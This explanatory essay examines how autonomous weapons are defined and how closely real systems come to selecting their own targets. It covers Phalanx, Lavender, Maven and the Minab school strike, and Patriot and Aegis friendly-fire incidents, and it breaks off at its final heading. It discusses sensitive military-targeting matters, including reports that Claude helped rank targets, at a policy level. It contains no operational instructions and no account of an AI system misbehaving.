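# Weapons that choose their own targets: how close existing systems come, and how they can be hacked or deceived

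## What it means for a weapon to select its own target

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. When its crew switches it to automatic, the gun searches for incoming threats, selects and tracks them, fires, and checks for a hit without another order. In the legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) observed that armed forces have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with hardly any civilians. Sari expects machine learning, in which software learns rules from examples, to let armed forces use them against more kinds of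 target and in more kinds of place.

Diplomats have discussed weapons that select their own targets in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. They still have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the same disagreement around the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. Much of the disagreement is about what "select" means, and how much of the selecting a person has to do before a weapon no longer counts as autonomous.

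### From search to strike

An attack begins with a search, in which a radar, a camera or a soldier scans an area until something stands out from the background. This is detection, and it shows only that an object is there. Identification establishes what the object is. A person or machine then decides whether to attack, and the strike follows. American planners divide the same sequence into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, where assessing means checking what the strike achieved. A machine can perform any of these steps while people do the rest. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) therefore argue that anyone who calls a weapon autonomous should say which steps it performs autonomously. They are much less concerned about software that tracks a target a person has already identified than about software that finds a target itself.

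A weapon usually identifies a target by comparing what its sensor picks up with a target profile that people have stored in it. The profile is the pattern the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signal, a heat signature or a class of image. A match shows that an object resembles the pattern but does not establish that it belongs to the enemy.

The missile or shell that does the damage rarely performs all of these steps, and so specialists speak of a weapon system: the sensor that finds the target, the person or computer that decides to attack it, and the munition. The parts may sit far apart. A patrol aircraft can spot an enemy ship and pass its position to a friendly one, which fires. Looking at the missile alone will not show who chose the target. Compare Phalanx with a fighter aircraft that carries AMRAAM, an American radar-guided missile for use against other aircraft:

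| Step | Fighter with AMRAAM | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search and detect | The aircraft's radar | The gun's own radar |
| Identify | The pilot, with the radar's help | Software, using limits that people have set |
| Decide | The pilot | Software, within the same limits |
| Strike | The missile, steering itself | The gun |
| Who can stop it | The pilot, until launch | The crew, if they react in time |

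Whether a weapon selects its own target does not depend on whether a person can stop the attack. A person chose what the missile would hit, even though nobody can call it back once it has left the aircraft. Phalanx selects its own targets because no person chooses the particular object it fires at, and the crew's ability to shut it down doesn't change that.

AMRAAM is a homing munition, one that steers itself onto a target a person has already chosen. It detects and follows the target with a seeker, which consists of a sensor and a processor. An early example of a homing munition, a German torpedo of 1943, steered towards the noise of ships' propellers. Homing munitions have little time or room to search, so firing one without knowing of a target is normally a waste. The distinction between homing and autonomous weapons is less clear when the seeker switches on only in flight. In a 2025 paper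 for the Geneva talks, which Sari quotes, the United States described such a shot as one where the operator expects the weapon to find the target that he or she means to strike. If the operator instead lets the seeker take any member of a class within a search area, Sari argues, the weapon starts to become an autonomous one. The same missile can be used either way, depending on what the pilot knows at launch. American pilots use the word "maddog" for launching AMRAAM so that it goes after whatever its radar finds first.

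Experts disagree about how much a weapon system includes. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that people should look for autonomy in the software that commands a drone, rather than in the drone. They would count any such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. This fits existing usage better than they allow, since military manuals already treat the computers and radio links that a weapon needs as part of the weapon system. But they also want the US rules to cover any military software whose actions can lead to a kill. On a plain reading, this includes target-recommendation systems, which analyse data and propose targets while people decide on the attack. Sari distinguishes these systems from weapons because a person must still make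 at least one decision between the proposal and the explosion.

### Three dimensions of autonomy

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, set out much of this vocabulary in his book *Army of None* (2018). He defines autonomy as a machine's ability to do a task on its own, and he objects to ranking machines on a single scale of autonomy. He looks separately at the task, the relation between the machine and its user, and the machine's sophistication. Any one of these can change without the others changing.

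Calling a machine autonomous means little without saying which task it does by itself. A modern car can brake by itself in an emergency, but the driver still chooses the road. Some American fighters have a system that pulls the aircraft up when a disoriented pilot is about to hit the ground, but the pilot does the rest of the flying. That system saved an F-16 over Syria. Mistakes are also more serious in some tasks than in others. If a robot vacuum cleaner shuts itself in the bathroom, the only harm is that the other rooms stay dirty.

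Writers classify these weapons by the person's place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon is semi-autonomous. It waits for a person before it acts, and attacks only the individual targets or target groups that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, a supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own while someone watches and can stop it. Phalanx in automatic mode works this way, and Scharre counted at least thirty countries with such defences. With a human out of the loop, the weapon is fully autonomous, and nobody can intervene after launch. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area and dives on radars whose signals match its stored library.

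These labels describe what a person could do, which may be more than the person does. An officer who must approve each of a computer's proposals is formally in the loop, but may approve them by reflex because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A supervisor on the loop needs enough time to react. Sailors near a Phalanx could disable it by hand, but a supervisor far from the weapon needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam by drowning out the signal so that the receiver cannot use it. An enemy can also spoof a signal, which means sending a false one that the receiver accepts as real. A weapon that navigates by a spoofed signal may go to the wrong place while its instruments appear to work normally.

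### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Sophistication causes the most confusion, because the everyday word "autonomous" suggests cleverness. Scharre uses thermostats to explain the usual terms. An old mechanical thermostat is automatic because it turns on the heating when the room gets cold. A programmable one is automated. It also takes account of the hour and the day of the week, but a user who knows the settings can still predict what it will do. A self-driving car is sophisticated enough to count as autonomous, because the passenger names a destination and the car works out how to get there. No programmer could list every pedestrian and traffic jam beforehand.

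Scharre then weakens his own distinction by arguing that the line between automated and autonomous is mainly in the user's mind. A machine seems autonomous until people learn how it behaves, after which they call it automated. His evidence is a "learning" thermostat in his home. He had set it to 70 degrees Fahrenheit for his return from a holiday but found the house at 84. The thermostat had followed its rules, but he had forgotten an energy-saving setting that took over when the hall sensor detected no movement. Lundgren and Wood also question the distinction. They quote a 2019 Red Cross paper that found no clear technical difference between the two terms, and they prefer a sliding scale.

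Scharre's claim describes well how people apply the labels, but it is too strong as a claim about the machines, because predictability depends on the machine and its surroundings as well as on the user. The thermostat is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because its owner could have looked up its rules. A program that has learned from thousands of images to tell a tank from a bus contains no such list of rules, and its builders may be as unable as its users to explain why it mistook a particular bus for a tank. Knowing the rule doesn't always help either. The German torpedo of 1943 followed a very simple rule, steering towards propeller noise, but the submarine that fired it also had a propeller, so the Germans had to keep the seeker off for the first 400 metres.

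A surprise of this kind in a weapon may lead to an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the first US directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012, listed human error, coding mistakes, loss of communications and enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends little on how sophisticated it is. Phalanx ranks as an automated system by sophistication, because a trained user can in principle trace its rules, but it is an autonomous weapon because no person picks its individual targets. A weapon with an advanced image-recognition program that shows possible targets to an officer and waits for the officer to choose is semi-autonomous, even though the program is far more sophisticated than Phalanx. The Congressional Research Service likewise notes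 that the American definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is.

### Three definitions and one ship's gun

The US Department of Defense has defined autonomous weapons since 2012 in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Under the current wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override, provided they need no further input to attack. The 2012 text said "human operator", but dropping "human" did not change the meaning because the directive defines an operator as a person. The directive's scope clause also covers guided munitions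 "capable of automated target selection", but excludes mines.

Under the American definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but that phrase is ambiguous. A column of tanks that a pilot can see is such a group. It is much less clear whether all the tanks in a valley, including those nobody has yet seen, also count as one. A broad reading would classify many autonomous weapons as semi-autonomous.

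The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines these weapons in nearly the same words as the Pentagon, as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. It has also said that the person who switches on such a weapon does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike, because these depend on what the sensors detect. In 2015 the committee specified that "select" included searching for or detecting, identifying and tracking targets.

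Britain for years used a much stricter definition. In a 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft, its Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry's wish to say this shaped its definition. The 2022 document that replaced the publication has a less strict definition, but it is still narrower than American usage.

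Phalanx, which has been in naval use since 1980, counts as an autonomous weapon under two of the three definitions. Under the American one, it is a supervised autonomous weapon from the moment the crew switches it to automatic. It also meets the Red Cross definition, because the crew does not choose which missile the gun will shoot at or when, although the crew knows the place fairly well, since the gun is bolted to the ship and has a short range. It falls far short of the older British standard because it only compares radar tracks with set limits and does not understand anyone's intent. British diplomats argued in Geneva in 2018 that Phalanx can detect a target from parameters its controller has specified but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning.

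The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a demanding definition in 2022. An autonomous weapon, they wrote, must be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also be able to change its own rules. Lundgren and Wood reply that no state could lawfully use such a weapon, because no one could test it properly beforehand, and that a definition should not decide in advance whether such weapons should be banned. Their objection is reasonable for weapons that rewrite their rules in the field, but Taddeo and Blanchard made that ability optional. Even a simple weapon can change its internal state, as a sea mine does when it counts passing ships and explodes under the fourth.

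Lundgren and Wood also criticize the broad definition. Taken literally, "select and engage" would cover a chatbot that picks foreign internet users and sends them propaganda, and it would exclude any weapon that is broken. They keep the broad definition as a base but add that the system must be a machine and that it should be judged as if it were working properly. They also leave room to specify details such as which steps the system performs alone and whether it attacks people or objects.

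### The argument over "select"

The American and Red Cross definitions both use the verb "select", but what counts as selecting remains unsettled. Suppose an officer orders a drone to search a valley for one type of armoured vehicle, and the drone finds one and destroys it. The officer selected the type of target, but the drone selected the particular vehicle. Lundgren and Wood would object to saying that the drone "selected" it, because they hold that machines execute processes and do not make decisions in the human sense. Sari argues that selection has always involved several acts. In NATO's planned operations, the alliance's governing council approves the sets of targets that planners may consider. Analysts study candidates, reviewers check whether attacking each one would be lawful, and commanders rank those that remain. Before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object in front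 of it is the one on the list.

Autonomous weapons do only the last part of this work. They search, match what they find against a target profile and strike, but people decide beforehand what the profile contains. Sari thinks it is unrealistic for now to expect a weapon to run the entire process on board, because it would need the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters, and no headquarters has automated the whole process either. He places a missile sent against one known target at the other extreme, since it does not select a target, however well it steers.

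The Geneva group has changed its wording several times. In 2019 it referred to autonomy in "identification, selection or engagement". The chair's draft of May 2025 cut this to "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting includes identifying. "Identify" was back by December, and the draft of 5 June 2026 describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. The "and" matters because fewer weapons qualify if the machine has to do all three. This suits governments that want to keep their ordinary homing missiles out of the definition. Others see a loophole, because a weapon would fall outside the definition if a person approved each of the machine's choices without scrutiny.

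Under the June draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have described a set of potential targets or their characteristics in advance, but not if they have determined "the specific target or group of targets". Phalanx seems to count as autonomous, since its crew works with a description of targets as fast objects coming towards the ship. But if the crew sees six missiles on another radar and switches the gun on to meet them, one could argue that they have determined a group of targets, and the draft does not clearly rule out that reading.

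Sari would go back to "select and engage", read "select" broadly, and focus on which parts of the selecting people did before they activated the weapon and which they left to it. Lundgren and Wood's slots lead to much the same question. It suits real weapons better than a yes-or-no question, because with nearly all of them people do some of the selecting and the weapon does the rest.

The question matters in practice because Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari reads this duty as applying to the particular object. Rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class, but the object a sensor detects may be a lorry, and an officer who sends a weapon to hunt for launchers cannot have checked a vehicle that nobody has seen yet. According to Sari, the Red Cross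 wants verification finished before launch, but Sari concludes that some of it has to happen afterwards. If nobody is in contact with the weapon by then, the only check left is the weapon's own comparison of the object with its target profile.

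## Lavender and Maven: software that proposes targets for people to approve

A target-recommendation system proposes targets, and a person must approve each one before an attack can go ahead. In principle, this is a stronger safeguard than the crew of an automatic gun can provide, but its value depends on how much the approver can find out about the target. Reporting on two such systems, Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System, suggests that approvers could sometimes find out very little.

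### Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation the Israeli magazine published with its sister publication Local Call. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war after October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to find targets. They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.

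The ratings came from machine learning. The army gave the program data on known members of the two groups, and the program learned which features they shared and looked for those features in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a machine of this kind without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, moving house often and changing phones every few months, though many civilians also move and change phones often in a war.

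Anyone rated above a certain threshold became a potential target. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when too few people qualified, because officers were under constant pressure to produce more targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, most of them supposed junior militants. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program started proposing police officers and civil defence workers. The 37,000 is therefore a count of people above a threshold that officers could change, not an estimate of how many fighters Hamas had.

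About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged about 90 per cent to be correctly marked, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not affiliated with Hamas. The real number could be higher, because a lower threshold for marking people lets in weaker matches. The staff were also checking for affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser standard than being a fighter. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and a program trained on such people will tend to mark others like them.

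It is unclear how many strikes followed from these lists. B. spoke of thousands of people killed in their homes. But another officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war. That is hard to reconcile with an approval that came after about two weeks.

The Israeli military rejects the account. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that the database is a list of people whom the army may attack. The military says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an assessment of the expected civilian harm for each one. It also denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one.

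That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. According to a recording and slides obtained by +972, he described a program that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said the army had used it in May 2021. The claims about checking are harder to test. The statement describes what the rules require and the six officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to Israel's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

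### What an officer can check in 20 seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The officers say the only check they had to make was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. If a Hamas fighter had given his phone to his brother and Lavender still treated whoever carried it as the fighter, an officer making only this check would hear a man's voice on the phone and approve the target.

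The check would have caught the error if the fighter had given the phone to his wife, but it cannot catch the error when the phone goes to a brother, a son or a male stranger. B. said that phones passed on in this way caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

In 20 seconds an officer could hear a voice and perhaps read a name and a rating. To find the mistake about the brother, he would have had to check who had been using the phone lately, compare that with other intelligence and work out why the program had rated the man so highly. He also could not establish in that time who else was in the house. Approval still depended on a separate estimate of civilian deaths, but two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 dead civilians for each junior militant. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man had come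 home so that the army could bomb him there. Sometimes nobody checked again before the strike, and the bomb fell after he had left.

The officers said the checks were so short because the army did not think junior militants were worth an analyst's time and had decided to treat mistakes statistically. A shortage of time doesn't fully explain them. Checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, so an officer with dozens to approve could have spent several minutes on each unless other duties filled his shift.

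### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The main product is the Maven Smart System, which *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes as an AI-based decision-support system.

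Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. Once an operator picks a target, another program ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. Maven then sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval and, after the strike, helps analysts assess the damage.

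An analyst can look inside a yellow box and see that the supposed rocket launcher is a lorry, but cannot check a rating derived from someone's phone calls in the same way. The visual check matters because the image recognition makes many mistakes; Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) put its accuracy at roughly 60 per cent.

The army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Probasco reported that about 20 people using it matched the performance of the best-known American targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had a staff of more than 2,000. In 2024, army leaders' goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and nobody checked anyone else's decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds. In March 2026, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence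 Agency, which then ran much of Maven's image analysis, said the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

Maven's largest documented use was in the American war with Iran in 2026, where it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) also reports that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. The strike figures cover targets hit with Maven's help, but don't include how many of them the software found or how many of its proposals people rejected.

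### The school at Minab

On the first day of that war, 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but officials involved have anonymously described the findings to Bloomberg, according to other newspapers.

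In their account, the original mistake was human. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who thought the compound had probably been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades.

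Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and all of them trusted the classification. They had more than 1,000 potential targets to review within days. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team looked at the site.

Some of the staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, people were relying on a check that the software did not perform. They may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, which is a less familiar kind of automation bias than readily accepting a computer's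 proposals or trusting an air-defence system too much, as Patriot missile crews did. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

### Whose choice is it?

Critics of such systems argue that when human approval is only nominal, the machine has in effect selected the target. In the officers' account, Lavender singled out each person from a population of 2.3 million. The officer's check changed the result only when the person was a woman. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An officer in his position also sees only the people the program puts forward, and he has little reason to refuse one when his superiors are demanding more targets.

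Defenders reply that people made the decisions that mattered. Officers chose the training data, set the threshold, accepted an error rate of 10 per cent and decided how many civilians they were prepared to kill. Lawyers can remove a target from the list, and commanders answer for the attack. Defenders argue that saying the machine chose would give all of these people an excuse. They can also point out that people choose badly without software. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Software might also leave more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

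The defenders are right about responsibility, although it has had little practical effect so far at Minab. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, even though UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. The argument about time is weaker, because an armed force can use the time it saves to attack more targets. RUSI concluded that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy, and the pace of the first day in Iran left little time for careful review. There is also little sign that such software spares civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm.

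Legal review protects civilians only if the lawyers have something to check the proposal against. At Minab, the legal advisers accepted the same wrong classification as everyone else. Military Times reported that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. CSIS describes a narrower role, in which language models answer questions, look for patterns and help with the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. If Military Times is right, lawyers may be starting their review from a justification that Claude wrote.

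People can be responsible for an attack without having selected the target. A Phalanx crew is responsible for what the gun shoots at, but doesn't pick the particular missile. If the six officers are telling the truth, Lavender selected many of the individuals, and the army was responsible for killing them. With Maven, whether a person or the software makes the selection depends on the target. If a compound had been on a list for years, people selected it. If the software finds a vehicle and an operator approves it in about a minute, the case is closer to Lavender, although the operator can at least look at the vehicle.

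### Why the definitions leave these systems out

Neither Lavender nor Maven is an autonomous weapon under the American or the Red Cross definition, because the software does not fire anything and a person must approve each target. A bomb or cruise missile that flies to coordinates someone has entered does not qualify either, because it does not choose its target. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a legal commentary, quotes the American definition and then discusses Maven together with Bullfrog, a gun that tracks drones and aims itself. Of the two, only Bullfrog comes close to meeting that definition.

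These definitions depend on whether a person has to approve the attack, but they set no standard for how carefully the person must check it. Approval after twenty seconds of listening to a voice counts the same as approval after a week of analysis. If an army removed the approval step and connected the same software directly to armed drones, the combined system would be an autonomous weapon, even though it would attack nearly the same people.

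Drawing the line there is practical because an inspector can tell from a system's design whether it needs human approval, while the quality of that approval varies with the officer, the workload and the day's orders. A rule about quality would need to specify, for example, what evidence the officer must see and how many targets he may approve in an hour. Governments show little interest in such a rule, and the 2026 Geneva text has weakened its wording on human review.

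## Patriot and Aegis: air defences that can fire without an order

Air-defence crews also approve targets that a computer proposes, but they may have only a minute to do it, and on some settings the system can fire without their approval. The best-known examples are two American systems: Aegis, which links the radar, computers and weapons on more than eighty US Navy warships, and Patriot, the US Army's missile battery against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Crews can run either one with a person in the loop or on the loop. Crews of both have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, and the official inquiries that followed provide unusually detailed evidence on these systems.

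### Why crews let a computer fire

A cruise missile that skims the sea stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is about 25 to 30 kilometres away. Flying at just under the speed of sound, it then reaches the ship in about a minute and a half. In that time the crew has to notice it, decide that it is hostile, work out how to hit it and fire, preferably early enough to try again after a miss. An attacker can make this much harder by firing several missiles at once from different directions.

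Scharre watched a crew practise at the Navy's Aegis school in Dahlgren, Virginia. Doing every step by hand, the sailors launched at a simulated target in well under a minute. At that speed, a crew engaging a large salvo one missile at a time would fire at only a few before the rest arrived. The school's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats, but that only ten or twelve people are on watch, and they may also be directing fighters and shooting at patrol boats.

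Holding fire is also dangerous. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had a Phalanx gun, but the crew had left it on standby. In January 2024 the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile about a mile from the ship in the Red Sea. Such a missile covers a mile in five or six seconds, too little time for an officer to review anything.

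A gun that fires this quickly can also hit the wrong target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

### The Aegis settings and the key

The officers and senior sailors who work with Aegis start drafting its rules for automatic fire, which the Navy calls doctrine, months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. Each doctrine statement describes a kind of radar track, which is the computer's running record of an object the radar is following. The statement may describe the track by its speed, direction and altitude, for example, and it specifies what the computer may do against it. The crew can combine settings, so that the computer may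 fire on its own at cruise missiles but needs a person's action to fire at aircraft. A ship that expects Chinese missiles will have different rules from one that expects Iranian missiles.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Prepare the shot and fire | In the loop |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Complete it, decide and fire | In the loop |
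| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Decide and fire | In the loop |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the shot and fires | Nothing, but can intervene | On the loop |

In the demonstration at Dahlgren, Semi-Auto cut the time to launch by more than half, and Auto-Special reduced it to a few seconds.

On every setting, a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch must be in place and turned to green before any weapon can fire. On red, it keeps voltage from reaching the launchers. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons for the captain, turned the key to green just before each practice shot and back to red right after, even in Auto-Special. The crew also showed that it could destroy its own missile in flight. When a ship reaches a new area, the crew uses the key to disable the weapons, then activates the doctrine and watches whether ordinary traffic would trigger it. Only the captain,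 or the tactical action officer with the captain's written authority, may activate doctrine with the weapons enabled.

The key makes it harder to say whether the officer or the computer selects the target. At Dahlgren there was a single track on the screen, so the officer knew what the computer would fire at, and turning the key was almost the same as ordering the shot. In a heavy attack the key would presumably stay on green while the computer picked one target after another, and the officer would decide only when to stop.

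Patriot crews in 2003 had fewer choices. They could set the battery to manual or auto-fire for each type of threat, and could keep the launchers on standby, which let the radar track targets but prevented firing. The designers had written the rules for recognising a threat years earlier, and the crews may not have known them well.

### Three incidents in Iraq

On the night of 22 March 2003, days into the American-led invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. When the second Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which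 homes in on radars.

The battery then sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. It received no answer. Scharre writes that the officer in charge, a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training, asked other Patriot units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might not have been in a position to see it. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

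The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists many causes. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the crew faced only the types that Iraq might have. The crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, although Scharre writes of seconds. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The rules of engagement allowed the shot, and a separate report by US Central Command, which FlightGlobal quoted, called it "perceived self-defence".

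The battery's equipment for encrypted IFF was working, and the inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the shot. The Tornado sent none, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Scharre writes that the battery could not have recognised any IFF signal from the aircraft because nobody had loaded the codes, but that was true only of the unencrypted codes. He also leaves open whether the crew had switched off the aircraft's IFF equipment, which the inquiry ruled out.

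A day later, south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery, disabling its radar but hurting nobody. The Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, according to Fox News, and the pilot took the battery for an enemy one.

The Army then ordered crews to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby. Crews now had to take two actions to fire at a supposed anti-radiation missile, making the launchers ready and approving the shot. Ballistic missiles leave less time to react, and at least one battery kept auto-fire on for them.

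On 2 April that battery, north of Kuwait on the road to Baghdad, detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Scharre writes that there was no missile, and that the track probably came from interference between Patriot radars, which the Army had placed along the road instead of spreading them over an area. The commander ordered the launchers from standby to ready. Because auto-fire was on, the launchers needed no further human action, and two interceptors launched immediately. They flew to where the missile should have been and switched on their seekers, which locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the interceptors and tried to evade them, but they killed him.

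According to Scharre, White's aircraft was answering IFF signals and appeared on the Patriot's own radar as an aircraft, but the ground computer had fired at a different track and the interceptors steered towards the object they found. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says instead that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. It also warns that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. In either version, no person selected White's aircraft or gave a separate order to fire. This is the only one of the three incidents in which a Patriot worked as an autonomous weapon.

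### How often the Patriots were wrong

Army investigators counted twelve engagements involving Patriots during the invasion. Three were friendly-fire incidents, a rate of 25 per cent, which the investigators called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board described the same events without calculating a rate, and judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable.

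The figure of 25 per cent combines two kinds of mistake, because it includes the incident in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot. Patriots fired on eleven occasions and hit friendly aircraft on two, or 18 per cent.

The board compared the incidents with the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile, so software that misclassified one flight in 4,500 as a missile would produce as many false targets as real ones. Patriots shot down one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. A test programme could easily miss an error that rare. But there were so few real missiles that nearly one Patriot engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft.

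The board said the Army had designed Patriot to work largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, but then used it in a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had also performed badly in exercises, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Testers had seen Patriot confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles before the war, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor included it in the crews' training.

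### Did the crews trust the computer too much?

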